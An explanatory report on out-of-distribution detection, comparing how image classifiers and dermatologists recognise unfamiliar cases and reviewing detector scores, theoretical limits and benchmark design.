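# Automated out-of-distribution detection compared with human recognition of unusual cases

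## What counts as a novel input and how detection is measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the automatic flagging of inputs that differ from the data used to train a machine-learning system. A *classifier*, a common type of such system, assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "benign" or "malignant". It learns to do this from *training data*, a collection of examples with known labels. New inputs from the same source and conditions as those examples are *in-distribution*, while inputs that differ from them in content, appearance or source are *out-of-distribution*. An ordinary classifier still gives an out-of-distribution input one of its usual labels, because it has no other option. Engineers therefore often add an *OOD detector*, which scores how unfamiliar each input is and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. Many organisations also rely on the people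 who see the cases to notice unusual ones.

*Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2019 contest that tested algorithms and dermatologists on the same images. Entrants built classifiers from 25,331 magnified images of skin lesions with eight diagnoses. The 8,238 test images also included conditions absent from the training data, such as scars, eczema and psoriasis, which belonged in a ninth category, "not trained". Eighteen dermatologists sorted images from a pool of 1,269 of these into the same nine categories. The algorithms did better than the doctors on most of the eight trained diagnoses, but on the untrained conditions the doctors were right 26% of the time and the algorithms 6%. The top 25 algorithms gave 47.1% of the untrained images a malignant diagnosis, most often basal cell carcinoma,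 probably because that cancer is pink, like most scars and inflamed skin. The winning team had trained a model on extra images of healthy skin, warts and cysts to catch the ninth category, yet the top algorithm identified only 1.6% of the images in that category.

### Novel compared with what

Dermatologists see eczema and psoriasis every day. In the contest, these diseases were new only to the algorithms, so a doctor could succeed by recognising a familiar disease and remembering that it was not one of the eight diseases. The 26% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well doctors recognise something they have never seen.

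A detector compares an input with its training set, while a person compares it with a lifetime of experience and with what they expect at that moment. An input can therefore be novel to either one but not the other. A large training archive may contain a tumour that a trainee has never seen. A dermatologist searching for melanoma may not notice a pen mark on the skin, despite having seen thousands, because people focused on one task can miss things unrelated to it.

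Many detectors make the comparison only indirectly. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that the popular methods measure either how uncertain the classifier is among its known labels or how far the input's internal features are from those of the training examples. Neither is the same as measuring whether the input came from a different distribution. A classifier that learned only to separate cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one of them if the aeroplane has a feature the classifier uses to tell them apart.

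It is hard to know what the reference set contains for very large models. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, compared 40 detection methods on medical and industrial images but left out foundation models such as CLIP, which links images with text. The pre-training data of such models probably included the public test images, or marks much like them. A detector built on such a model has a broad and poorly documented reference point, rather like a person's.

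### Six kinds of novelty

| Kind | What differs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Far OOD | The content, plainly | A street number shown to an animal classifier |
| Near OOD | The content, though the input closely resembles the training data | A rare skin disease shown to a classifier for common ones |
| Covariate shift | The appearance or source; the correct labels stay the same | Images from a different hospital's camera or, as a *local artefact*, ink beside a mole |
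| Contextual anomaly | The combination or setting of familiar elements | An adult's knee X-ray in a newborn's file |
| Hidden change | Nothing visible, only the behaviour when someone acts on it | A brake pedal that looks as it always did but no longer slows the car |
| Population drift | The mix of cases over time, while each case looks ordinary | A clinic whose patients grow slightly older every year |

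Research on detectors has concentrated on the kinds of novel input in the upper half of the table. A survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), divides distribution shift into covariate shift and *semantic* shift, a change in which categories occur. Near and far OOD are degrees of semantic shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats covariate and semantic shift as independent and needing separate detectors. One detector would flag a bicycle as an unknown category, and the other would warn that a system is operating at night, when the categories may be familiar but the system is likely to perform worse.

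Researchers disagree on whether a detector should flag covariate shift. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a suite of benchmark tests, defines a data source as OOD when nearly all of its probability lies in a region where the reference data have almost none. This probability covers inputs and labels together, so for a set of animal pictures, a car is OOD because its label never occurs there, but a blurry dog is in-distribution because it is still a dog. Anthony and colleagues count ink on a skin image as OOD even though the diagnosis is unchanged. They trained their skin classifiers only on images free of ink, rulers and colour charts, so ink was new to the classifiers. Purple ink cut accuracy by 20 percentage points and black ink by 9. Flagging a change in appearance that leaves the label unchanged is therefore scored as a correct detection in Anthony and colleagues' study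 but as a false alarm under the OpenOOD definition.

A model may also fail because of a feature it saw often in training. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) reports a test in which researchers photographed 130 moles and melanomas with and without violet surgical marker and ran both sets of images through a neural network approved for medical use in Europe. The network correctly classified 84.1% of the benign moles without ink, but only 45.8% with it. The study suggests that many melanomas in the training images had markings beside them. If so, the ink was familiar to the network, which had learned to associate it with cancer.

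The line between near and far OOD also varies. For CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as aeroplane, bird and truck, Zhang and colleagues draw it by content, with pictures of bottles or apples as near and digits and textures as far. For ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes make such judgements ambiguous, they draw it by how well existing detectors perform on each dataset, so low scores on near OOD partly result from the sorting. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) lists the datasets iNaturalist and OpenImage-O as near OOD for ImageNet, but Zhang and colleagues classify both as far. Readers therefore need to know which pictures were in the test to interpret a claim that a method "works on far OOD".

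Scoring inputs one at a time is a poor way to detect population drift. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, use a small example to distinguish OOD inputs from outliers. Suppose the training values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the new values cluster tightly around 0. Each new value is among the most typical of the training distribution, but the new values taken together show that the source has plainly changed. Hidden change is harder still to detect. If a change shows only when somebody presses a pedal, neither a score computed from a photograph nor a careful look at the photograph can reveal it.

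### Three achievements that studies confuse

When a study reports that a person or a machine "coped with" novel inputs, it may mean any of three things. *Correct handling* is giving the right answer to a novel input, such as classifying a benign mole as benign whether or not there is ink on the skin. *Novelty recognition* is noticing that the input is unlike earlier ones. *Error recognition* is knowing that the model's answer to the input is wrong.

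With near and far OOD, recognising that an input is novel also means recognising that the classifier's label is wrong, since every label on its list is wrong. Under covariate shift, however, a classifier may label the blurry dog correctly, and flagging it then wastes somebody's time. Errors also occur on ordinary inputs, such as a lesion of a familiar type that is hard to tell from another. In the skin contest, choosing "not trained" could reflect different achievements in the two groups. An algorithm that chose it had recognised novelty, while a doctor who chose it may simply have diagnosed psoriasis, which is closer to correct handling.

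Changing what a test rewards can reverse its result. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) argue that the real purpose of OOD detection is to recognize errors. A detector should therefore reject any input the model gets wrong, whether or not it is new, and accept any input the model gets right. They compared a simple baseline, which uses the classifier's highest class probability to judge how unfamiliar an input is, with GradNorm, which uses the model's gradients. On FPR95, an error rate for which lower is better, the baseline was 27.54% worse than GradNorm when all ordinary ImageNet test images counted as images to accept, but 16.55% better when only the correctly classified ones did. A weakness of their criterion is that it counts a strange input as one to accept if the model guesses its class correctly by luck.

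### Measures of detection

A detector gives each case a score and flags it as novel if the score passes a chosen threshold. The *hit rate* is the share of novel cases that the detector flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of ordinary cases that it wrongly flags. A stricter threshold lowers both. The *AUROC* is the area under the curve that plots hit rate against false-alarm rate over every possible threshold. It equals the probability that a random novel case scores as more unfamiliar than a random ordinary one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. Some works, including the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), instead describe it as the probability that the ordinary case scores higher on familiarity, which gives the same number.

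*FPR95* is more sensitive to such reversals. In this report, it means the false-alarm rate when the threshold is set to catch 95% of novel cases. Zhu and colleagues, like *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models*, treat the ordinary inputs as the class to find, and their FPR95 is the share of novel inputs the detector misses when it accepts 95% of ordinary ones. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical imaging benchmarks, treats the novel inputs as the class to find but still sets the threshold to accept 95% of the ordinary ones. The same detector could therefore be reported with very different FPR95 values, depending on the definition. For example, if ordinary scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and novel scores have mean 2.5 and standard deviation 2, catching 95% of the novel cases gives a false-alarm rate of about 79%, whereas accepting 95% of the ordinary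 cases misses about 33% of the novel ones.

People usually answer "odd" or "not odd" and give no score. Psychologists therefore use *d′* (d-prime), the distance between the score distributions of novel and ordinary cases in standard deviations, on the assumption that each judgement rests on an internal score of some kind. They estimate it from a single pair of rates as

d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate),

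where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both sets of scores are normal with equal variance, the difference between a random novel score and a random ordinary one is itself normal, with mean d′ and standard deviation √2. The chance that this difference is positive is the AUROC, so

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2).

An AUROC of 96% corresponds to a d′ of about 2.5 if the scores for familiar and novel inputs are normally distributed with equal spread. Real scores may not meet these conditions, so the conversion allows only a rough comparison between a person's answers and a detector's curve.

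| AUROC | d′ | False-alarm rate when catching 95% of novel cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 95% |
| 75% | 0.95 | 76% |
| 90% | 1.8 | 43% |
| 96% | 2.5 | 20% |
| 99% | 3.3 | 5% |

### When novel cases are rare

None of these measures depends on how common novel cases are, but the usefulness of a flag does. If 10 of 10,000 cases are novel, a detector with a 95% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate flags about 9.5 of the novel cases and about 499.5 of the others, so fewer than 2% of its flags are correct. According to the table above, such a detector has an AUROC of 99%. With an AUROC of 96% and the same hit rate, a detector would raise about 2,000 false alarms, and fewer than one flag in 200 would be correct.

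Zhang and Wischik give the general relation in the form of Bayes' rule. If α is the share of cases that are novel, and LR is the likelihood ratio (how much more probable the observation is for a novel case than for an ordinary one), then the probability that the case is novel is

1 / (1 + (1 − α)/(α·LR)).

For a flag, LR is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, here 0.95/0.05 = 19. If one case in a thousand is novel (α = 0.001), only 1.9% of flags are right. Combalia and colleagues aimed for five untrained images in each set of thirty that their dermatologists saw, and at that rate 79% of the same detector's flags would be right. A detector can therefore look dependable on a test set with many novel cases even if almost all its flags would be wrong in a clinic where such cases are rare. For imbalanced data, *Out-of-Distribution Detection* also recommends the area under the precision-recall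 curve, where precision is the share of flags that are right. This area depends on how common novel cases are in the test set, which may be very different from how common they are in the clinic.

The share of flags that are correct also depends on what counts as novel. *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2021) describes skin cases in which 26 common conditions make up about 80% of the total and hundreds of rarer ones make up the remaining 20%, some with a single example each. A classifier trained only on the 26 common conditions would meet an unfamiliar disease in about one case in five. About 83% of flags would be correct if the detector still caught 95% of unfamiliar cases and wrongly flagged 5% of familiar ones, even though the unfamiliar diseases look much like those in its training set.

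## How detectors score unfamiliarity and what theory says they can miss

A detector can compute its score from the classifier's output, from the classifier's internal features or from a separate model of the training data. Engineers can also train the classifier on sample outliers to make its output more useful for detection. In the formulas below, a higher score means a more unfamiliar input, although many papers reverse the sign.

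### Scores from the classifier's output

For an input x, a classifier with K classes computes K numbers called *logits*, f₁(x) to f_K(x), one per class. The *softmax* function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(k | x) = exp(fₖ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)).

The classifier chooses the class with the highest probability. *Maximum softmax probability*, the simple baseline in Zhu and colleagues' comparison, treats that probability as a measure of familiarity, so the unfamiliarity score is

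1 − maxₖ p(k | x).

This score needs no extra data or training. It assumes that a classifier will be unsure which label to give a novel input.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A two-class classifier with logits of 5 and 3 gives its first class a probability of 88%, and so does one with logits of 15 and 13. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of detectors on images of plant disease, notes that softmax discards the absolute size of the logits, while the *energy score* keeps it. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define this score as

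E(x) = −T · log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)/T),

where T is a constant, the temperature, which is 1 in the examples here. The energies in the two-class example are about −5.1 and −15.1, so the second input looks much more familiar.

Liu and colleagues compare two images scored by a network trained on CIFAR-10, one from CIFAR-10 and the other from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The highest softmax probabilities were almost the same, 1.0 and 0.99, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. The probabilities were so close because the logarithm of the highest softmax probability equals the energy plus the highest logit. For familiar inputs, the energy tends to be lower and the highest logit higher, so the two partly cancel.

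The energy score relies on energy reflecting how common similar inputs were in training. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) explains that if exp(fₖ(x)) is proportional to the probability of seeing input x with label k, then the energy equals −log p(x) minus a constant, which does not affect how inputs rank. However, ordinary training does not enforce this relationship, so any match between energy and frequency is a by-product of how the network learned. For example, adding 10 to every logit of one input lowers its energy by 10 but leaves its softmax probabilities, and therefore the training loss, unchanged.

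### Overconfidence far from the training data

Scores based on the output can fail even on inputs extremely far from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for networks built from *rectified linear units* (ReLUs) in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

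As long as no unit switches between these two states, each logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The space of possible inputs therefore splits into a finite number of regions, each with its own linear formulas. If someone multiplies an input x by a growing factor c, the scaled input may cross several regions, but it eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on,

fₖ(cx) = c(vₖ · x) + aₖ,

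where vₖ and aₖ are fixed for that region. The gap between the highest logit and any other now grows in proportion to c, apart from a constant. With two classes and a gap of g, the classifier's confidence is

1 / (1 + e⁻ᵍ).

A gap of 2 gives 88% confidence and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. As c increases, confidence approaches 100%, even though the input looks less and less like the training data.

The theorem holds for almost every starting input, as long as no two classes have the same vₖ in the final region. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network breaking this condition. Raising the temperature does not solve the problem, because dividing every logit by the same number only makes the gap grow more slowly. It also follows from the formula that the energy score can fail in the same way. If the highest logit itself rises with c, the energy falls without limit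 and the input looks more and more familiar.

Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. To test how much this matters, Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until a classifier was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor needed was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 classifier. They then moved the scaled noise back into the valid range of pixel values. Across four ordinary classifiers, at least 98.7% of the resulting images still received more than 95% confidence. These images are valid but artificial, so the experiment does not measure how often a camera would produce an image that has this effect.

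In a *radial basis function network*, by contrast, each logit is a weighted sum of terms that shrink with distance from the training examples. For an input far from all of them, every logit approaches zero and each of the K classes receives a probability of about 1/K, so a softmax detector would correctly treat the input as unfamiliar.

### Distance from the training examples

Just before it computes the logits, a classifier represents the input as a list of numbers, its *features*, written z here. To build a *Mahalanobis* detector, an engineer runs the training set through the classifier and records the average feature values μₖ for each class. The engineer also computes the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the features vary and how they vary together. The score of a new input is its squared distance from the nearest class average, adjusted for this variation:

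minₖ (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ).

If the features are uncorrelated, a difference of 5 in a feature with a standard deviation of 1 adds 25 to the score, but the same difference in a feature with a standard deviation of 10 adds only 0.25. The method assumes that each class forms a single oval cloud of points, that the clouds have similar shapes and that novel inputs fall outside them.

A *nearest-neighbour* detector stores the features of the training examples and measures the distance from a new input to the kth closest one, z₍ₖ₎:

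‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖.

Setting k above 1 makes the score depend less on a single odd training example. This method does not require the features to form oval clouds, but it still assumes that novel inputs have different features from familiar ones.

Both distance methods can often detect the scaled-up inputs that softmax scores miss, because a ReLU network's features usually grow with the input and so move away from those of the training examples. The methods are worse at detecting novel inputs that resemble the known classes, because a network can learn to tell those classes apart without learning the features that would distinguish the novel inputs.

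### Likelihood under a generative model

A *generative model* learns to estimate the probability density p(x) of the inputs and needs no class labels. The usual score is −log p(x), on the assumption that novel inputs have a lower density than ordinary ones.

One such model, a *normalizing flow*, applies a reversible function that turns an image x into a list of numbers z of the same size. Training adjusts the function so that the resulting numbers follow a simple distribution, usually a normal one. The general formula in Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024), *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, can be written compactly as

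log p(x) = log p_Z(z) + log |det(dz/dx)|,

where p_Z is the simple distribution and the last term corrects for the way the function stretches or compresses space.

Zhang and Wischik recount that Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) trained a generative model on CIFAR-10 and measured the density it assigned to unseen images. House numbers from SVHN had a higher density than the CIFAR-10 test images. A detector that flags low-density images would therefore tend to flag the familiar animals and vehicles before the unfamiliar house numbers.

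A normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions shows how this can happen even with a perfect model. Suppose each input consists of 1,000 independent values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is highest at the centre, where every value is zero. An input's squared distance from the centre is the sum of 1,000 squares, each averaging 1, so a typical input lies about √1000, or 31.6, away. Nearly all inputs lie between 29 and 34 away, and fewer than one in a billion billion lies within 25. The density at the centre is about 10²¹⁷ times that at a typical input, but density is probability per unit of volume, and the region near the centre has so little volume that almost no inputs fall there. A likelihood detector would still rate an input of 1,000 zeros as the most familiar one possible.

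Researchers disagree on what causes the failure with real images. Nalisnick and colleagues suggest that the SVHN images "sit inside" the CIFAR-10 distribution, with a similar average but less variation. This matches Zhang and Wischik's example of tightly clustered new values. If the new values have a standard deviation of 0.1, their average log density is −0.92, compared with −1.42 for ordinary values. Viviers and colleagues describe evidence that normalizing flows mainly capture correlations between nearby pixels rather than a picture's content. Zhang and Wischik also describe work by Serrà and colleagues, who found that visually complex images tend to have low densities, whether or not they are familiar. These explanations are compatible, and a model's bias towards pixel patterns could worsen a failure that even a perfect model would have.

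*Typicality tests* check whether the density of new inputs is close to the usual density of ordinary inputs, not just whether it is high. For N inputs, the score is

| −(1/N) Σₙ log p(xₙ) − H |,

where H, the entropy, is the average of −log p(x) for ordinary inputs. This test would flag the input of 1,000 zeros. With a large enough N, it would also flag the tightly clustered values, so it can detect some population drift that no single case would reveal. For single inputs, another version measures how steeply the log density changes around the input. Viviers and colleagues report that this version does well on several benchmarks but that theoretical work has found kinds of outlier that typicality tests miss. The 1,000-dimensional example has a simple one: an input with one value of 31.6 and 999 zeros. Its density and its steepness are both typical, yet the distribution would practically never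 produce it.

Zhang and Wischik prefer to use the likelihood ratio from Bayes' rule, p_out(x)/p_in(x), as the score. By a standard statistical result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test has a higher hit rate at the same false-alarm rate. However, the ratio requires the distribution of novel inputs, p_out, which is usually unknown. Zhang and Wischik show that many repairs amount to different guesses at it:

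- Using p(x) alone is equivalent to assuming that novel inputs are spread evenly over all possible inputs.
- Ren and colleagues alter training images to destroy their content but keep their background statistics, and fit a second model to the results.
- Serrà and colleagues compress each image and use the length of the compressed file, L(x), in bits. The score becomes −log₂ p(x) − L(x), which stops complex images from looking novel merely because they are complex.

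Each repair works only to the extent that its guess resembles the novel inputs that actually occur.

Li and colleagues use two overlapping normal distributions to show that a more accurate density model can be a worse detector. The ordinary values have a mean of 0, the novel ones have a mean of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the ordinary values has an AUROC of about 86%, because it also scores large negative values as novel. A wrong model with a mean far below zero scores larger values as more novel and reaches about 92%. In this example, the likelihood ratio produces the same ranking as the wrong model.

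### Training on sample outliers

*Outlier exposure* adds a collection of outliers to the classifier's training. The classifier learns the usual labels for ordinary inputs x, and learns to spread its probability evenly over the classes for outliers x′. Training minimises

average[−log p(y | x)] + λ · average[−(1/K) Σₖ log p(k | x′)],

where y is the correct label and λ sets the weight of the outliers. The second average is smallest when every class receives a probability of 1/K. After training, the detector can use maximum softmax probability as before.

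Liu and colleagues adapted this idea to the energy score. They add a penalty when an ordinary input has an energy above a limit m_in or an outlier has an energy below a limit m_out:

max(0, E(x) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − E(x′))².

The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of web pictures, with images that also appear in the CIFAR sets removed. Hein and colleagues instead used noise, altered to make the classifier as confident as possible. This training reduced the share of scaled noise images classified with more than 95% confidence from 99.9% to 3.4% for CIFAR-10, but only to 50.2% for a classifier of house numbers. As their theorem predicts, enough scaling could still produce extreme confidence outside the range of valid images.

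All these methods assume that the sample outliers resemble later novel inputs. Li and colleagues tested a related method that gives outliers their own class. They trained a classifier to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the "unseen" class. The classifier recognised bottles and cans as unseen, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

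Outlier exposure, which trains a model to be unsure about many unusual images, can also make it less accurate on those it could have classified correctly. When Li and colleagues applied it to a CIFAR-10 classifier, it improved detection on most sets of unfamiliar categories. However, accuracy fell by more than 10% on images whose appearance had changed but whose correct labels had not.

### What ordinary examples alone can teach

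Each method depends on an assumption about what novel inputs look like. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 paper, ask whether any algorithm can work without such an assumption. They consider sets of distribution pairs, where each pair has one ordinary and one novel distribution. They call detection *learnable* for a set if some algorithm, given enough ordinary examples, comes close to the best achievable performance on every pair in the set. They prove that detection is not learnable if the set includes every possible pair.

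The main obstacle is overlap between the training distribution and the novel one. If both can produce the same input, the best decision depends on how often each does so, but ordinary training data contain no information about the novel distribution. Two situations can therefore have identical training data but require opposite decisions about the same input.

Removing the overlap is not enough. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) strengthened this part of the result in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showing that it holds even with no limit on the detector's complexity or the number of training examples. A finite training set always leaves gaps between its examples, and these may contain novel inputs or ordinary ones missing from the set. If a rare form of mole is missing from the training images, those images cannot show whether it belongs to the ordinary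 distribution. A detector that accepts everything in the gaps risks missing novel inputs, while one that rejects everything there causes false alarms.

Garov and Chaudhuri also show that if a share α of inputs is novel, no learning method can guarantee an expected error rate below α(1 − α), even when the distributions of familiar and novel inputs do not overlap. When 10% of inputs are novel, this limit is 9%, barely better than the 10% error rate from never flagging anything.

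Detection is possible if every novel input lies more than a known distance τ from every possible ordinary input. A detector can then accept any input within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It will never accept a novel input, and its false alarms will become rarer as more training examples fill in the ordinary region. This is a nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1 and a threshold of τ. If the ordinary region also has a known maximum size, engineers can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. Garov and Chaudhuri prove similar results for some near OOD inputs, assuming that the density of one of the distributions changes smoothly.

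These positive results help explain why detectors work on many benchmarks despite the general impossibility result. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable for images that clearly differ from the training set in both content and style, but that no single algorithm will work everywhere. The distance rule also needs a measure that places novel inputs far from ordinary ones. Two photographs of the same dog may differ greatly in pixels, and a poor set of features may place a dog and a cat at almost the same point.

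The impossibility results apply to any method that has only ordinary examples and makes no assumptions about unusual ones. A dermatologist who recognises psoriasis in a set of moles uses knowledge from outside that set, so the results do not limit the dermatologist.

### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues object that detectors measure uncertainty or distance instead of novelty. This objection would hold even with unlimited ordinary data. Several of their experiments show the difference between these measures and novelty.

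One classifier was trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then shown dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost completely with those of the cats, and a Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 53.7%, close to chance. The network had learned to separate cats from vehicles, and dogs share with cats most of the features useful for that.

Li and colleagues then estimated how much of the error comes from the features and how much from the score. For networks trained on ImageNet, they built an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on the features of both ordinary and novel images. Even with this information, which real detectors lack, the oracle could not fully separate the harder sets. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any detector that uses those features, although a more flexible oracle might have reduced it. They also used novel images to choose the combinations of features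 that best revealed novelty, which raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector by more than 10 percentage points on average. The best combinations for one kind of novel image made detection worse on others, so engineers cannot choose them without knowing which kind the detector will encounter.

Output-based scores confuse ambiguous inputs with unfamiliar ones. Many ordinary ImageNet pictures show objects from several classes, so a classifier has good reason to be unsure about them. Output-based detectors separated these pictures from novel ones with an AUROC of only about 60%. Conversely, the classifier was as confident about novel pictures of striped textures as about ordinary images, and detection was close to chance.

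Another common approach measures how much several plausible versions of a model disagree, on the theory that they disagree when they lack relevant data. Li and colleagues point out that more ordinary data makes the versions agree everywhere, including on novel inputs. In a small experiment with three classes, detection got worse as the training set grew.

Zhu and colleagues argue that the real purpose of a detector is to reject errors, which gives a reason to use uncertainty about the label even though it may be a poor measure of novelty. It is a sensible measure of the risk of a wrong label. A classifier is more likely to mislabel a picture of several objects, so flagging the picture can be useful even though it is a false alarm in a test of novelty. This may explain why maximum softmax probability beat GradNorm when Zhu and colleagues gave credit for rejecting errors.

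The reply works only for low-confidence errors. If a cat-and-dog classifier labels an aeroplane a dog with high confidence, a detector based on its output misses both the novelty and the error. Output-based scores are therefore easier to defend as filters for doubtful answers than as evidence that an unflagged input is familiar.

### What large pretrained models change

Many image systems now start from a large model pretrained on a broad collection of pictures, which reduces the problem of missing features. A model that has seen many kinds of animal is likely to have features that separate dogs from cats, even if its final task is only to tell cats from trucks. Li and colleagues found that larger models and more pretraining generally improve detection.

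Progress was slow on novel categories that closely resemble ImageNet classes. The largest model tested, a version of DINOv2 pretrained on internet-scale data, still had more than 5% error with the oracle. Real detectors did worse, and much of the difference came from features irrelevant to the novelty.

Making a model larger also does not remove the conflict between density and familiarity. Li and colleagues trained normalizing flows of several sizes on pictures of faces and tested them on CIFAR-10. The models that fitted the faces better were not consistently better at detecting the CIFAR-10 pictures. The Diffusion Transformer, a more recent type of generative model, also failed when they used its training loss as the score.

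The overconfidence theorem does not apply to many large models because they are transformers, which repeatedly rescale their internal values and so lack the fixed linear regions that the proof requires. Their confidence need not approach 1 as an input grows, but they can still be highly confident about novel inputs. Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet models, including transformers, with output-based detectors set to accept 95% of ordinary images. On average, the detectors missed more than 60% of novel images.

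The learnability results also still apply. Broad pretraining helps because, like sample outliers, it provides information about inputs outside the classifier's own training set. If the pretraining data do not help distinguish a kind of novelty, detecting it still depends on an assumption that cannot be tested with ordinary examples.

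## Benchmark tests of detectors, from obvious to subtle novelty

Researchers cannot use ordinary examples to check a detector's assumption about novel inputs, so they test the detector on inputs they have chosen as novel. Their choice strongly affects the scores.

### How a benchmark is built

A benchmark pairs a classifier's training set with two sets of test inputs, one ordinary and one made up of outliers. For the ImageNet part of OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues use classifiers trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million training images. Their ordinary test set is 45,000 of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, which is held out from training. The outliers come from five other datasets with categories that ImageNet lacks. Each detector scores every test image, and the AUROC summarises how well the scores separate the two sets. Using a detector in practice also requires choosing one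 score threshold, often the one that accepts 95% of ordinary images.

Many detectors also have adjustable settings, such as which network layer supplies the features. Some earlier researchers chose these settings on the test images themselves, which inflated their results. Zhang and colleagues set aside 5,000 ordinary images and 1,763 outliers for choosing settings, and these outliers share no category with the test outliers. They apply the same rule to outliers used in training. In the first version of OpenOOD, training and test outliers shared some categories, so a detector could learn to recognise some of the "unknown" categories before the test. The corrected procedure still favours the detectors, because the outliers for choosing settings come from OpenImage-O, which also supplies one of the test sets.

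Zhang and colleagues also dropped some older outlier sets whose images contained obvious processing artefacts. A detector could score well on these by detecting the artefacts rather than the unfamiliar objects.

### Errors in the test images

Some outlier sets contain pictures of known classes. For example, a photograph labeled as an unfamiliar plant may also show a bee, which is an ImageNet class. It is reasonable for a detector to accept this picture, but the benchmark counts that as a miss.

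A small share of such pictures can make a detector's scores much worse. Suppose that 10% of the outliers really show known classes and that an otherwise perfect detector cannot tell them from ordinary images. Its AUROC is then 95% instead of 100%. To catch 95% of the supposed outliers, it must flag half of the mislabelled ones, and a threshold that low also flags half of all ordinary images. Its FPR95 is therefore 50% instead of 0%.

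*In or Out?* (2023) introduced NINCO, a set of 5,879 outlier images in 64 classes. Its creators inspected every image to confirm that it showed no ImageNet object. Many detectors worked better than earlier tests had suggested, because some of the supposed outliers they had missed in those tests did show ImageNet objects. However, many combinations of detector and classifier failed even the simplest checks, which *In or Out?* calls unit tests.

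ImageNet-OOD is a larger collection of the same kind. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes it as 31,807 manually selected images from 637 classes, meant to test for new categories, not changes in appearance. Its images come from ImageNet-21k, which is much larger than the 1,000-class ImageNet.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) objects that NINCO and ImageNet-OOD take their outliers from outside the process that produced ImageNet's test images. The outliers may therefore differ in appearance as well as category, and a detector could exploit the difference in appearance. Zhang and colleagues share this concern, and they include a dataset from the same source as the ordinary images in each of their near-OOD groups. A common source reduces the difference but may not eliminate it.

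*Fi-ImageNet-1k* instead looks for outliers inside ImageNet's validation set. An earlier project had relabelled all 50,000 images and found 2,597, or 5.2%, that fit none of the 1,000 classes. Most benchmarks count these as ordinary images, so correctly flagging one counts as a false alarm. If all 2,597 are outliers, even a perfect detector could reach an AUROC of only about 97.4%. Differences of a point or two between high-scoring detectors may then reflect labelling errors.

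Selection can also make a test set artificially hard. ImageNet-O consists of images chosen because classifiers mislabel them with high confidence, so a detector's low score on it partly reflects that selection. The set is useful for finding weaknesses, but it does not show how often a detector would fail on novel images not selected for difficulty.

### Scores on far and near novelty

The 2023 results of Zhang and colleagues show how much difficulty varies with the kind of outlier. The table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged over the datasets in each group. ASH, introduced in 2023, simplifies the network's internal activations before computing a score.

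| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy score | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

On ImageNet, ASH beat the 2017 softmax baseline by more than 10 AUROC points on far OOD but by only 2 on near OOD. If scores were normally distributed with equal spread, ASH's far-OOD AUROC of 95.7% would mean a false-alarm rate of about 21% when catching 95% of novel images. Its near-OOD AUROC of 78.2% would mean a rate of about 71%, which is too high for most uses.

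Sorting the ImageNet datasets by difficulty explains part of the gap between the near and far groups, but not why newer methods improved much less on the near group.

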